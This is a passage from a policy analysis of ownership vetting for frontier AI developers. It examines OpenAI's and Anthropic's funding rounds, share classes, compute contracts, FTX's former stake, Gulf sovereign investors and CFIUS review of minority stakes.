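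The lower valuation did little harm by itself. Raising $15 billion at $1.25 trillion means selling 1.2 percent of the company, compared with 1 percent at $1.5 trillion. The shortfall in the amount raised mattered more but was still bearable. According to Deutscher, OpenAI ended the third quarter with revenue running at $50 billion a year, so the $15 billion gap between the original target and the amount raised by November 12 was less than four months of revenue. But the company had more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments, and a series of such rounds would become a serious problem.

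The search for replacement investors is more worrying for anyone proposing vetting. In 2025 co-investors had asked SoftBank for more than it had to offer, so a refused fund would have been easy to replace. In the autumn of 2026, according to Kommersant, OpenAI was planning to fill the funding gap through family offices and wealthy individuals. Losing the UAE group then would have hurt OpenAI more than losing an investor of the same size a year earlier.

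### Which holdings would cross a threshold

SoftBank has announced its own percentage. The other figures below are estimates of shares of equity, which may differ from shares of votes.

| Holder | Approximate stake | Above 5 percent | Above 10 percent | Above 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23 percent | Yes | Yes | No, though it was in October 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 21 percent | Yes | Yes | No |
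| SoftBank | 13 percent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 6 percent | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | 3.5 percent | No | No | No |

Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27 percent when OpenAI restructured. The new shares OpenAI has sold since then would have reduced that to about 23 percent, or slightly more counting whatever Microsoft bought in March. In February, OpenAI valued the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, at over $180 billion, which is about 21 percent of $852 billion. The estimates for Amazon and NVIDIA are what each paid divided by the same $852 billion, excluding any small earlier holdings.

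No owner's stake would therefore meet a 25 percent threshold, although the Foundation would count as a controller under any sensible test. A 10 percent threshold would cover the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank. The law would also have to specify whether existing owners must apply. If it covered only new purchases, the Foundation and Microsoft could keep their stakes without approval, and of the three, only SoftBank's recent investment would depend on a regulator's approval.

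Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would add Amazon, but Amazon could have stayed below it by investing about $7.5 billion less, since 5 percent of $852 billion is $42.6 billion. It would have had reason to file only if it strongly wanted the votes or influence that came with the extra money. NVIDIA is already below 5 percent. A test of controlling influence might still cover both companies, because OpenAI buys computing power from Amazon and chips from NVIDIA.

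The recent rounds alone did not bring the UAE investors close to any of these thresholds. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 percent stake costs $62.5 billion, over four times what the November round had raised by the middle of the month. Even if MGX had supplied all the money raised by then and all of the $12 billion that smaller investors added in March, it would have gained only about 2.6 percent. SoftBank's stake shrank slightly in November despite its new investment, because other investors bought most of the new shares. A rule based only on percentages would probably not have applied to any investment in that round.

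### Why concentration makes one refusal matter more

The March round would have been more exposed to the loss of a single large investor. Losing SoftBank or NVIDIA would have removed a quarter of the $122 billion, and losing Amazon about 40 percent. The other investors supplied $12 billion in total. They would have had to invest three and a half times as much to replace SoftBank, and about five times as much to replace Amazon.

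If the smaller investors had doubled their contribution, OpenAI would still have fallen $18 billion short without SoftBank, or 15 percent of the round. Without Amazon, it would have fallen $38 billion short, or 31 percent, which would have come close to choking its fundraising. The remaining large investors could also have put in more, but that would have moved them closer to a threshold or over it.

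Concentrating a round in a few investors raises the chance of a large loss, even if the average loss stays the same. If every investor had an independent 5 percent chance of refusal, the expected loss before any replacement would be 5 percent of the round, or about $6 billion, however many investors shared it. With three dominant investors, there would be about a 14 percent chance that the authority refused at least one of them, removing a quarter or more of the money. If 40 investors each supplied an equal amount, at least ten would have to be refused for the same loss, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 50,000. The 5 percent rate is only an illustration, and real refusals would not be independent, since an authority that rejects one cloud company may well reject another for the same reason.

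Substitute investors might not pass vetting easily either. Few investors can invest $30 billion, and most of those that can are technology companies and sovereign funds, which a vetting authority would examine with particular care.

One advantage of having only a few large investors is that the authority has few files to read and can start early. It may also be reluctant to refuse an investor that supplies a quarter of a company's funding, and may impose conditions instead. That would protect the developer's funding but make the vetting weakest for the investors with the most influence.

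## Anthropic's non-voting shares and its 2026 listing

If large investors will fund a frontier AI developer without a say in how it is run, a vetting law that covers only investors with influence should do little to limit its fundraising. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most direct test so far. In November 2026 investors paid about $119.5 billion for its shares, and none of them gained the power to outvote its founders.

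### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, divides its common stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
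| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The trustees have no financial interest in the company and appoint their own successors. One of them is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the bank stress test of 2009.

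The founders' control has limits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

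Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A vetting law would have to apply to the buyer at that point, since a single purchaser of Amazon's whole stake would immediately become one of the largest voting shareholders.

Whether such a law covered Anthropic's present owners would depend on whether it counted equity or votes. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, before slight dilution by the underwriters' extra shares. A 10 percent threshold based on equity would cover both, while one based on votes would exclude them and cover the founders' company, which has no claim on profits. New York's disclosure rule probably won't cover Amazon and Google either, because the listing raised Anthropic's threshold from 5 percent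 to 50.

### The November sale

Anthropic began marketing the listing on November 10, planning to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). That would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion. Eight days later, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026).

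The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) put the Class A total at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. On the same day, seven companies bought 313,253,007 Class N shares, also at $83, for about $26 billion. The buyers were the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and NVIDIA, an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC, and the cloud companies Google and Microsoft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the company's Form 8-K, a notice to the US securities regulator, gives the same number and price for the Class N shares.

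Anthropic had already arranged about $12.5 billion of the $26 billion. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward its earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. The other five buyers supplied the remaining $13.5 billion or so, roughly 11 percent of what Anthropic received from the whole sale.

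If a vetting law had kept all seven companies away, Anthropic would have lost 22 percent of its proceeds before any replacement, though it could still have drawn on Google's and AMD's earlier promises. Public investors could probably have filled much of the gap. Between November 10 and November 18, Anthropic added 155 million shares to the public offering and still sold them above the planned price range. Those shares were worth almost $13 billion at the final price, about half of what the seven companies paid. However, some public investors may have bought partly because Anthropic's suppliers were buying too, and might have been less keen if a regulator had turned the suppliers away.

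Vetting would hardly have affected buyers in the public offering. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5 percent stake costs $75 billion, so one investor would have needed to buy four-fifths of the offering to acquire one.

### What the equal price is worth as evidence

Shares with and without votes sold for the same $83, but this is only weak evidence that investors place no value on votes. A vote is valuable when it might change a decision, and Class A votes rarely can while the founders hold 50.1 percent. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". In a company that nobody controls, investors might pay noticeably more for voting shares.

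The Class N buyers also agreed to buy their shares privately at the public offering price, on condition that the listing went ahead, without bidding against anyone. They knew their shares would generally gain votes on resale, so they did not have to worry about finding a buyer who would accept non-voting stock.

The seven investors also had business reasons to buy. Five already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and the other two make memory and chips for the industry. A supplier that expects an investment to help it keep much larger orders might pay $83 for a share it would otherwise value at $75. If so, the shares were discounted for their missing votes, but the price doesn't show it.

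The amount raised is better evidence than the price. Investors put more than $90 billion into Class A shares after reading that they would have almost no say. They also had reason to expect this from technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41 percent did, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

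Ritter also found that technology companies with two or more classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that taking votes away from investors improves a company, because usually only the founders of the most sought-after companies can insist on keeping control. A developer that investors were less eager to own might find non-voting shares much harder to sell.

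Demand for Anthropic's shares had limits too. EconoTimes notes the valuation was below the $2 trillion some had expected. The shares fell to about $82 within a week of the listing, then rose above $110 on December 1, around the time large stock indexes added them. Index funds have to buy the shares in their index, whatever the company's voting rules.

### The private rounds, the cash and the compute bills

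Anthropic had already raised a great deal privately. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists the largest rounds and their leaders, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) gives details of Series G:

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Leaders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
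| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Sequoia, Coatue |

The earlier rounds were much smaller. In 2021, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million. The venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in 2023 that gave it representation on the board. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought non-voting shares in 2022, so Anthropic's use of such shares predates its relationship with the cloud companies.

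Anthropic sold about 6 to 8 percent of the company in each of the four large rounds. To reach 5 percent in one purchase, an investor would have had to buy nearly two-thirds of Series G or almost all of Series E. A 5 percent threshold would therefore have had little effect on any single round, though it might have applied to an investor who bought in several.

Anthropic had spent little of this money by the autumn. Mowshowitz puts the total it had raised at $141 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on September 30, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. The listing and the Class N sale added about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

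Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Its amended prospectus of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic will pay this over many years. The final prospectus listed about $70.7 billion as due in the twelve months after September 30, or just under $6 billion a month.

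At that rate, the money Anthropic held in September would have covered its commitments for 22 months even if it had earned nothing. It had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. A three-month vetting delay would have been a nuisance to a company in this position. But Anthropic built its reserve when investors were eager, and the same delay would hurt a developer with less cash much more.

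Anthropic's longer-term position is less secure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to buying computing years in advance, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If they did, Anthropic would need leniency from its suppliers, some of which are also its largest shareholders, as well as money from new investors.

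### Whether an owner without votes is passive

Class N shares carry no general votes, but a stake is not passive if its holder can steer the company through contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly do so, because each owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells Claude to its own customers and makes competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

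Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

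As a rough yardstick, the Federal Reserve's 2020 control rule sets a 5 percent limit on business dealings for investors with 10 to 15 percent of a bank's votes. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments average $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11 billion to Amazon. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and loss imply expenses of about $70 billion a year, so the payments to Google would be roughly 24 percent of its expenses and those to Amazon 16 percent. Neither company has the votes that would bring it under the rule, but if their shares did carry votes, both would be well over the limit. These percentages will fall if Anthropic keeps growing.

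Some of the investors' money also depends on how much business Anthropic does with them. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google's remaining financing depends on revenue targets and on conditions in computing agreements with third parties, and Google may defer the part linked to revenue. Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion, but only to cover the rent on equipment that it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9 percent and rises to 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

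Zinner reports that the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake is above its cap, so either Amazon has waived the cap or the two percentages are calculated differently. Because the investors can waive them, a regulator could not rely on these caps to limit ownership.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much influence these arrangements create. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the capacity milestones behind Amazon's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that the prospectus identifies principal holders and related parties by their voting shares, so Anthropic's largest investor-suppliers fall outside the sections meant to reveal such ties. A vetting authority could ask for the full contracts, which would be useful even if it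 approved every owner.

Amazon and Google would each put their own interests at risk by trying to dictate to Anthropic, which is a good reason to doubt that they can. Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and Sean calculates that this minimum is about 19 percent of the cloud business's backlog of orders. Anthropic also runs its models on several kinds of chips from competing suppliers, though in May it described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. Zinner also cautions that a supplier's contractual rights are not evidence that it has used them to pressure the company.

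The contracts would matter most if Anthropic's sales fell and it needed to renegotiate. Amazon could then gain influence despite holding non-voting shares, even if it had been passive in better years. Anthropic could hardly ask Amazon to accept lower payments without discussing what Amazon wanted in return, such as earlier access to models or a larger share of Anthropic's computing orders.

A supplier can also influence a developer without owning any of its shares. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, which was not among the Class N buyers, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI's right to cancel is a stronger threat than anything known about the Amazon or Google contracts, and a law that vetted only owners would not cover it.

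Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic without getting votes, so a law that restricted only votes would probably drive away little of their money. Restricting their computing contracts would affect much more of what they get from owning the shares.

### What competition authorities have found

In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes or shares of revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could also gain access to technical and financial information that other companies did not have.

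The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers and could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped build one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and encouraged investment across the industry. The report predates the very large contracts of 2026, so it is better evidence of how a cloud investor can gain influence than of how much Amazon or Google has now.

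British law applies a test closer to that of ownership vetting. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal in which one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, the lowest of three levels of control. A stake of more than 25 percent usually gives material influence. The CMA may also find it at 15 percent, or occasionally lower, and it considers board seats and commercial or financial dependence as well as the shares.

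It reached different results for three partnerships:

| Partnership | Decision | What the CMA found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review the deal, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but had not moved up to actual control |

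Anthropic said it was independent and that its investors did not reduce its freedom to work with others. Amazon said it had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic. Google said it did not demand exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology and that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers. Microsoft welcomed the CMA's decision on OpenAI and said the partnership promoted competition and responsible development.

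The Microsoft decision is the strongest evidence that an investor can have influence without votes, since Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. The CMA considered how far OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, and noted that this reliance had recently fallen. The Google decision, by contrast, suggests that a non-voting stake combined with a large cloud contract does not automatically give influence, at least while the developer has other suppliers.

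Neither decision settles how the CMA would treat these investments in 2026. Google's contract and stake have both grown since the CMA cleared its partnership with Anthropic, and the CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence. A new deal between Amazon and Anthropic would probably not escape review because of low British sales, as the earlier one did. The minimum for British sales has risen from £70 million to £100 million, but that is still well under 1 percent of the $33 billion in revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

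## FTX and sovereign funds as owners of AI developers

The doubts about Amazon and Google as owners concern their influence, but a fitness test mainly targets owners who are dishonest or whose money belongs to somebody else. Anthropic has had such an owner in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which supplied $500 million, or about 86 percent, of the $580 million funding round Anthropic announced in April 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* puts FTX's stake at 8 percent and, like other reports from 2024, dates the purchase to 2021.

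FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, on seven criminal counts, according to Cryptonews' *Saudi Investors Barred from FTX’s Anthropic Stake Sale Over National Security Concerns*. Fortune (2023) described FTX's investment in Anthropic as a jackpot that Bankman-Fried stumbled on while allegedly squandering customers' money, partly on massive loans to FTX executives.

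### Whether a fitness test would have stopped FTX

Many vetting laws would not have covered FTX's purchase of Anthropic stock. FTX held class B shares, which had no votes, according to CryptoRank. A law that counted only votes would have excluded them, and a safe harbor for passive stakes would probably have exempted them. A law with a threshold of 5 percent of the equity would have covered the purchase. A 10 percent threshold might have too, because FTX's share was probably above 8 percent at the start, before Anthropic sold a lot of new stock over the next two years.

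Suppose the law did apply and FTX filed in early 2022. Bankman-Fried had no criminal record, and well-known investors had backed the exchange. One of them, the venture firm Sequoia, had its own money at risk but still missed the fraud and lost about $200 million on FTX. A supervisor with 60 working days would probably not have done better by checking FTX's reputation.

The check on sources of money had a better chance of working. A supervisor could have asked FTX to prove, with audited accounts and bank records, that the $500 million belonged to FTX and not to its customers. FTX could have forged the records, and the supervisor would have had little to compare its answers with, because no bank supervisor had examined FTX as the Federal Reserve had examined Mitsubishi UFJ. FTX could also have withdrawn to avoid the questions, in which case Anthropic would have lost the money without any authority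 refusing the investment.

FTX would therefore most likely have passed a routine test. A demanding test might have kept it out, but a law applying that test to every investor would also delay a lot of legitimate investment.

Losing FTX would have hurt Anthropic badly. The other investors in the round supplied $80 million, and Anthropic had raised only $124 million the year before. To keep the loss below a third of the round, other investors would have had to supply about $307 million more, several months before ChatGPT drew investors to AI companies. Anthropic raised $450 million in the round that Spark Capital led in 2023, so it could probably have replaced the money eventually, but a year is a long wait for a company that needs to buy computing power. Of the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, FTX's is the one where refusing a single owner would most plausibly have choked a developer's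 fundraising.

Anthropic itself would have gained little if FTX's investment had been refused. It had already received the money when FTX failed, and FTX had no voting rights to misuse. The main victims were FTX's customers. Bank vetting mostly protects the depositors of the bank that an investor wants to buy, so a law modelled on it would not have been designed to protect the investor's own customers.

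### The 2024 sale

FTX's bankruptcy estate had to raise money to repay customers, so it put its Anthropic shares up for sale. In March 2024 it filed to sell most of them for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The Block reported that the sale covered 29.5 million shares and 24 buyers, or about $30 a share. CryptoRank gives the valuation as $18.4 billion. The sale would bring in more than FTX had paid for its entire stake.

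ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, agreed to buy more than half of the shares. It was to pay about $500 million for 16.6 million shares, or roughly 2.7 percent of Anthropic at that valuation. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, was to pay about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity about $45 million.

Anthropic's executives cited national security in ruling out Saudi money, according to Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a republished CNBC report based on unnamed sources. Founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge potential buyers but took no part in the sale talks, according to PYMNTS.

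Anthropic vetted its prospective owners itself, with no published standard and no appeal for rejected investors. It is unclear why it accepted Abu Dhabi but excluded Saudi Arabia. Cryptonews pointed out that Saudi Arabia had been building closer ties with China, but that may not have been the executives' reason.

The exclusion doesn't seem to have held up the sale, since the estate found two dozen other buyers. But the sale is weak evidence that a developer can turn away a rich state without losing money, because Anthropic was not the one raising it. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, who would have borne the loss if the exclusion had lowered the price. A refusal is better evidence when the company needs the cash. Anthropic took a different view of Gulf money the following year.

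### Amodei's message and the Gulf funds

In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar even though this would enrich dictators, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He was unhappy about this but thought it difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

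Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, contrasts this with a 2024 essay in which Amodei argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the message, Amodei tried to reconcile the two positions by limiting investors to narrow, "purely financial" stakes that would give them no leverage over the company.

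Amodei also complained about having to decide alone. Other companies were gaining an advantage by working more and more closely with Gulf states, and a developer that held back would fall behind. OpenAI already had an Emirati state investor behind its $500 billion data center project. Amodei's complaint is, perhaps unintentionally, an argument for a law. If a rule covered every American developer, each could lose a Gulf investor without a domestic rival gaining it. The rule would not help against foreign competitors.

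HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, has invested in xAI, a rival developer owned by SpaceX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was the first Gulf fund to join one of Anthropic's own rounds after the message. Anthropic named it as a "significant" investor in the $13 billion round of September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source the company had previously ignored. A month after the round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025), Amodei met representatives of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, to discuss raising more. MGX joined the next round in February 2026. Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, also bought shares.

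| Investor | Government | Purchases | Role or reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC | Abu Dhabi | FTX's shares, 2024 | About $500 million |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | February and May 2026 | A co-lead in February, with hundreds of millions of dollars planned |
| QIA | Qatar | September 2025, February and May 2026 | "Significant" investor in 2025 |
| GIC | Singapore | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Led the February round with Coatue; over $4.5 billion in all |
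| Temasek | Singapore | May 2026 | "Significant" investor |

QIA (2026) announced on May 28 that it had joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, its third in a row. Anthropic (2026) published a long list of the round's investors that day, which includes GIC, MGX and Temasek but not QIA. Companies choose which investors to name in such announcements, but an ownership law would require them to name every owner above its threshold.

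GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, gave commercial reasons for investing in Anthropic, citing the company's lead in selling AI to businesses, its management and its technical depth (GIC, 2026). Abu Dhabi's aims look wider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after ChatGPT started a global race for dominance in AI, and that MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Semafor reports that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and that its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

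### How much of the money came from states

The total for GIC comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, which also puts GIC's stake after the listing at about 1 percent. GIC supplied about 4 percent of the $108 billion raised in the three rounds, even though it led one of them and co-led another. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms but need not provide most of the money.

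MGX's part in the February round was smaller still. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported two days before the announcement that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. At the time, Anthropic expected to raise more than $20 billion, and it eventually raised $30 billion. On those figures, losing MGX would have reduced the round by at most about 3 percent, and other investors would probably have made up the difference because demand was so strong.

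These sums are hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning, most likely because of timing. When he wrote the message, Anthropic's latest round had raised $3.5 billion, and few people would have predicted rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion within a year. The calculation also omits QIA's contribution, which may have been larger than MGX's. Still, the evidence on GIC and MGX suggests that Anthropic could have done without either of them in 2026.

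### What rights the funds received

The announcements of the February and May rounds mention no board seat, veto or special access to Anthropic's models for any state fund. This is weak evidence that the funds got none of these, because companies rarely put such terms in a press release. Large investors in private companies commonly get regular financial information and a right to buy into later rounds, and these funds may have had both. Such rights usually end when a company lists its shares.

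ATIC bought shares that had no votes when FTX owned them. The state funds that invested later may have votes. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners, which these funds are not, so they more likely hold ordinary Class A shares. If GIC's 1 percent stake is in Class A, GIC has about 0.7 percent of the general vote, more than Amazon, which owns nearly 15 times as much of the company.

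None of the known stakes comes near a 5 percent threshold. Abu Dhabi has bought through more than one company, and a law would have to specify whether to add their holdings together, as it would for GIC and Temasek. Adding them would make little difference. Even if new Anthropic shares had never diluted Abu Dhabi's 2.7 percent stake from 2024, MGX would have had to buy about $20 billion of stock in the May round to bring the total to 5 percent. Existing commitments from cloud companies made up $15 billion of that round, so MGX would have needed 40 percent of the rest.

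These funds are less clearly passive than their percentage stakes suggest. GIC said after the November listing that it would stay invested and that its partnership with Anthropic extended beyond financial backing, according to Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*. That probably means something harmless, such as introductions to customers. But if a safe harbor covered only purely financial investors, which was Amodei's own condition for Gulf money, GIC might have to explain what else the partnership involves.

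### Leverage without votes

A fund with no votes can still influence a company that expects to need its money again. Amodei conceded in the message to staff that the implicit promise of investing in future rounds could give the funds "some soft power" and make it harder for Anthropic to resist further requests. Amodei also worried that the company might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests.

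A sovereign fund can influence a developer without threatening it. Managers who hope to raise $5 billion from the fund next year might decide against publishing research that embarrasses its government, or be more willing to build a data center in its country. A vetting authority would struggle to detect this influence, because no contract records it and the fund may not have asked for anything.

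The strength of such leverage depends on how easily the company could replace the fund. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion and a sovereign fund offers $5 billion of it. If other investors would supply $4 billion in its place, the developer risks only $1 billion by offending the fund. If they would supply only $1 billion, the developer risks $4 billion and has a strong reason to accommodate the fund. The developer would face the same shortfall if a regulator barred the fund, so the more leverage a fund has, the more its exclusion would reduce fundraising. Anyone who argues that vetting sovereign funds would badly damage fundraising therefore also concedes that those funds have considerable influence.

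By this measure, the Gulf funds had little leverage over Anthropic by the end of 2026. The company had well over $200 billion on hand after the listing and could sell more shares to the public. OpenAI was more exposed, because Emirati investors were reportedly the largest backers of its November round, which fell short of its original target. MGX has stakes in three competing developers, so it can move its money to whichever is most cooperative, but if it causes trouble for a company whose shares are in high demand, it may lose its place in the next round.

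The harshest public criticism has been that Anthropic is inconsistent. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI or face an era of authoritarian AI. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) objected that the paper does not mention Abu Dhabi's ownership of part of the company, and called Abu Dhabi a repressive and authoritarian monarchy. Anthropic declined to comment and MGX did not respond. A week earlier, MGX had said it was excited to support Anthropic's safety research and its expansion of computing capacity (The National, 2026). Biddle's charge has some force, but to show that Abu Dhabi influenced Anthropic, a critic would need to identify a decision the company made differently because of Abu Dhabi.

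MGX would probably pass an ordinary fit-and-proper test. The fund is rich, its money comes from a known government, and its managers have experience with large technology investments. Its critics object to the state behind it and what that state might want from an AI developer, which a test designed to catch someone like Bankman-Fried doesn't cover. National security reviews do cover this, and some foreign investors in American companies already have to go through one at CFIUS.

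## United States screening of foreign investors and its effect on start-up funding

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has reviewed foreign takeovers since 1975, and a 2018 law extended its reach to minority stakes in start-ups. The extension shows what happened to young American technology companies when the government began to review some of their investors. It is only a partial test of ownership vetting, because CFIUS reviews only foreign investors and judges whether a deal threatens national security, which can be true even when the buyer is honest.

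### What the 2018 law made reviewable

Before 2018, CFIUS could review a foreign investment only if it might give the investor control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended its reviews to some investments that would not give control. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) attributes the change to growing concern that Chinese investors were acquiring sensitive American technology through such investments.

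The minority rule applies to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI developer probably qualifies on at least one of these grounds, though that depends on which technologies the government controls and what data the company holds. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, CFIUS can review a foreign investor's stake in such a business if it brings any of these rights:

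- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's place at board meetings or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in the company's key decisions, other than by voting shares

The rule on minority stakes sets no minimum percentage. In an example from eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, a 4 percent stake is reviewable because the investor has the right to send an observer to board meetings. Investors from a few close allies, such as Britain and Canada, can qualify for an exemption from this rule, but they still face review when they take control of a company.

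Buying 10 percent or less of a company's votes purely as a passive investment doesn't count as taking control, and CFIUS cannot review the purchase if it also brings none of the listed rights. An investor above 10 percent loses that protection, and CFIUS would have to judge from the facts whether it has control. SoftBank, which owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, is above this threshold if its votes match its equity.

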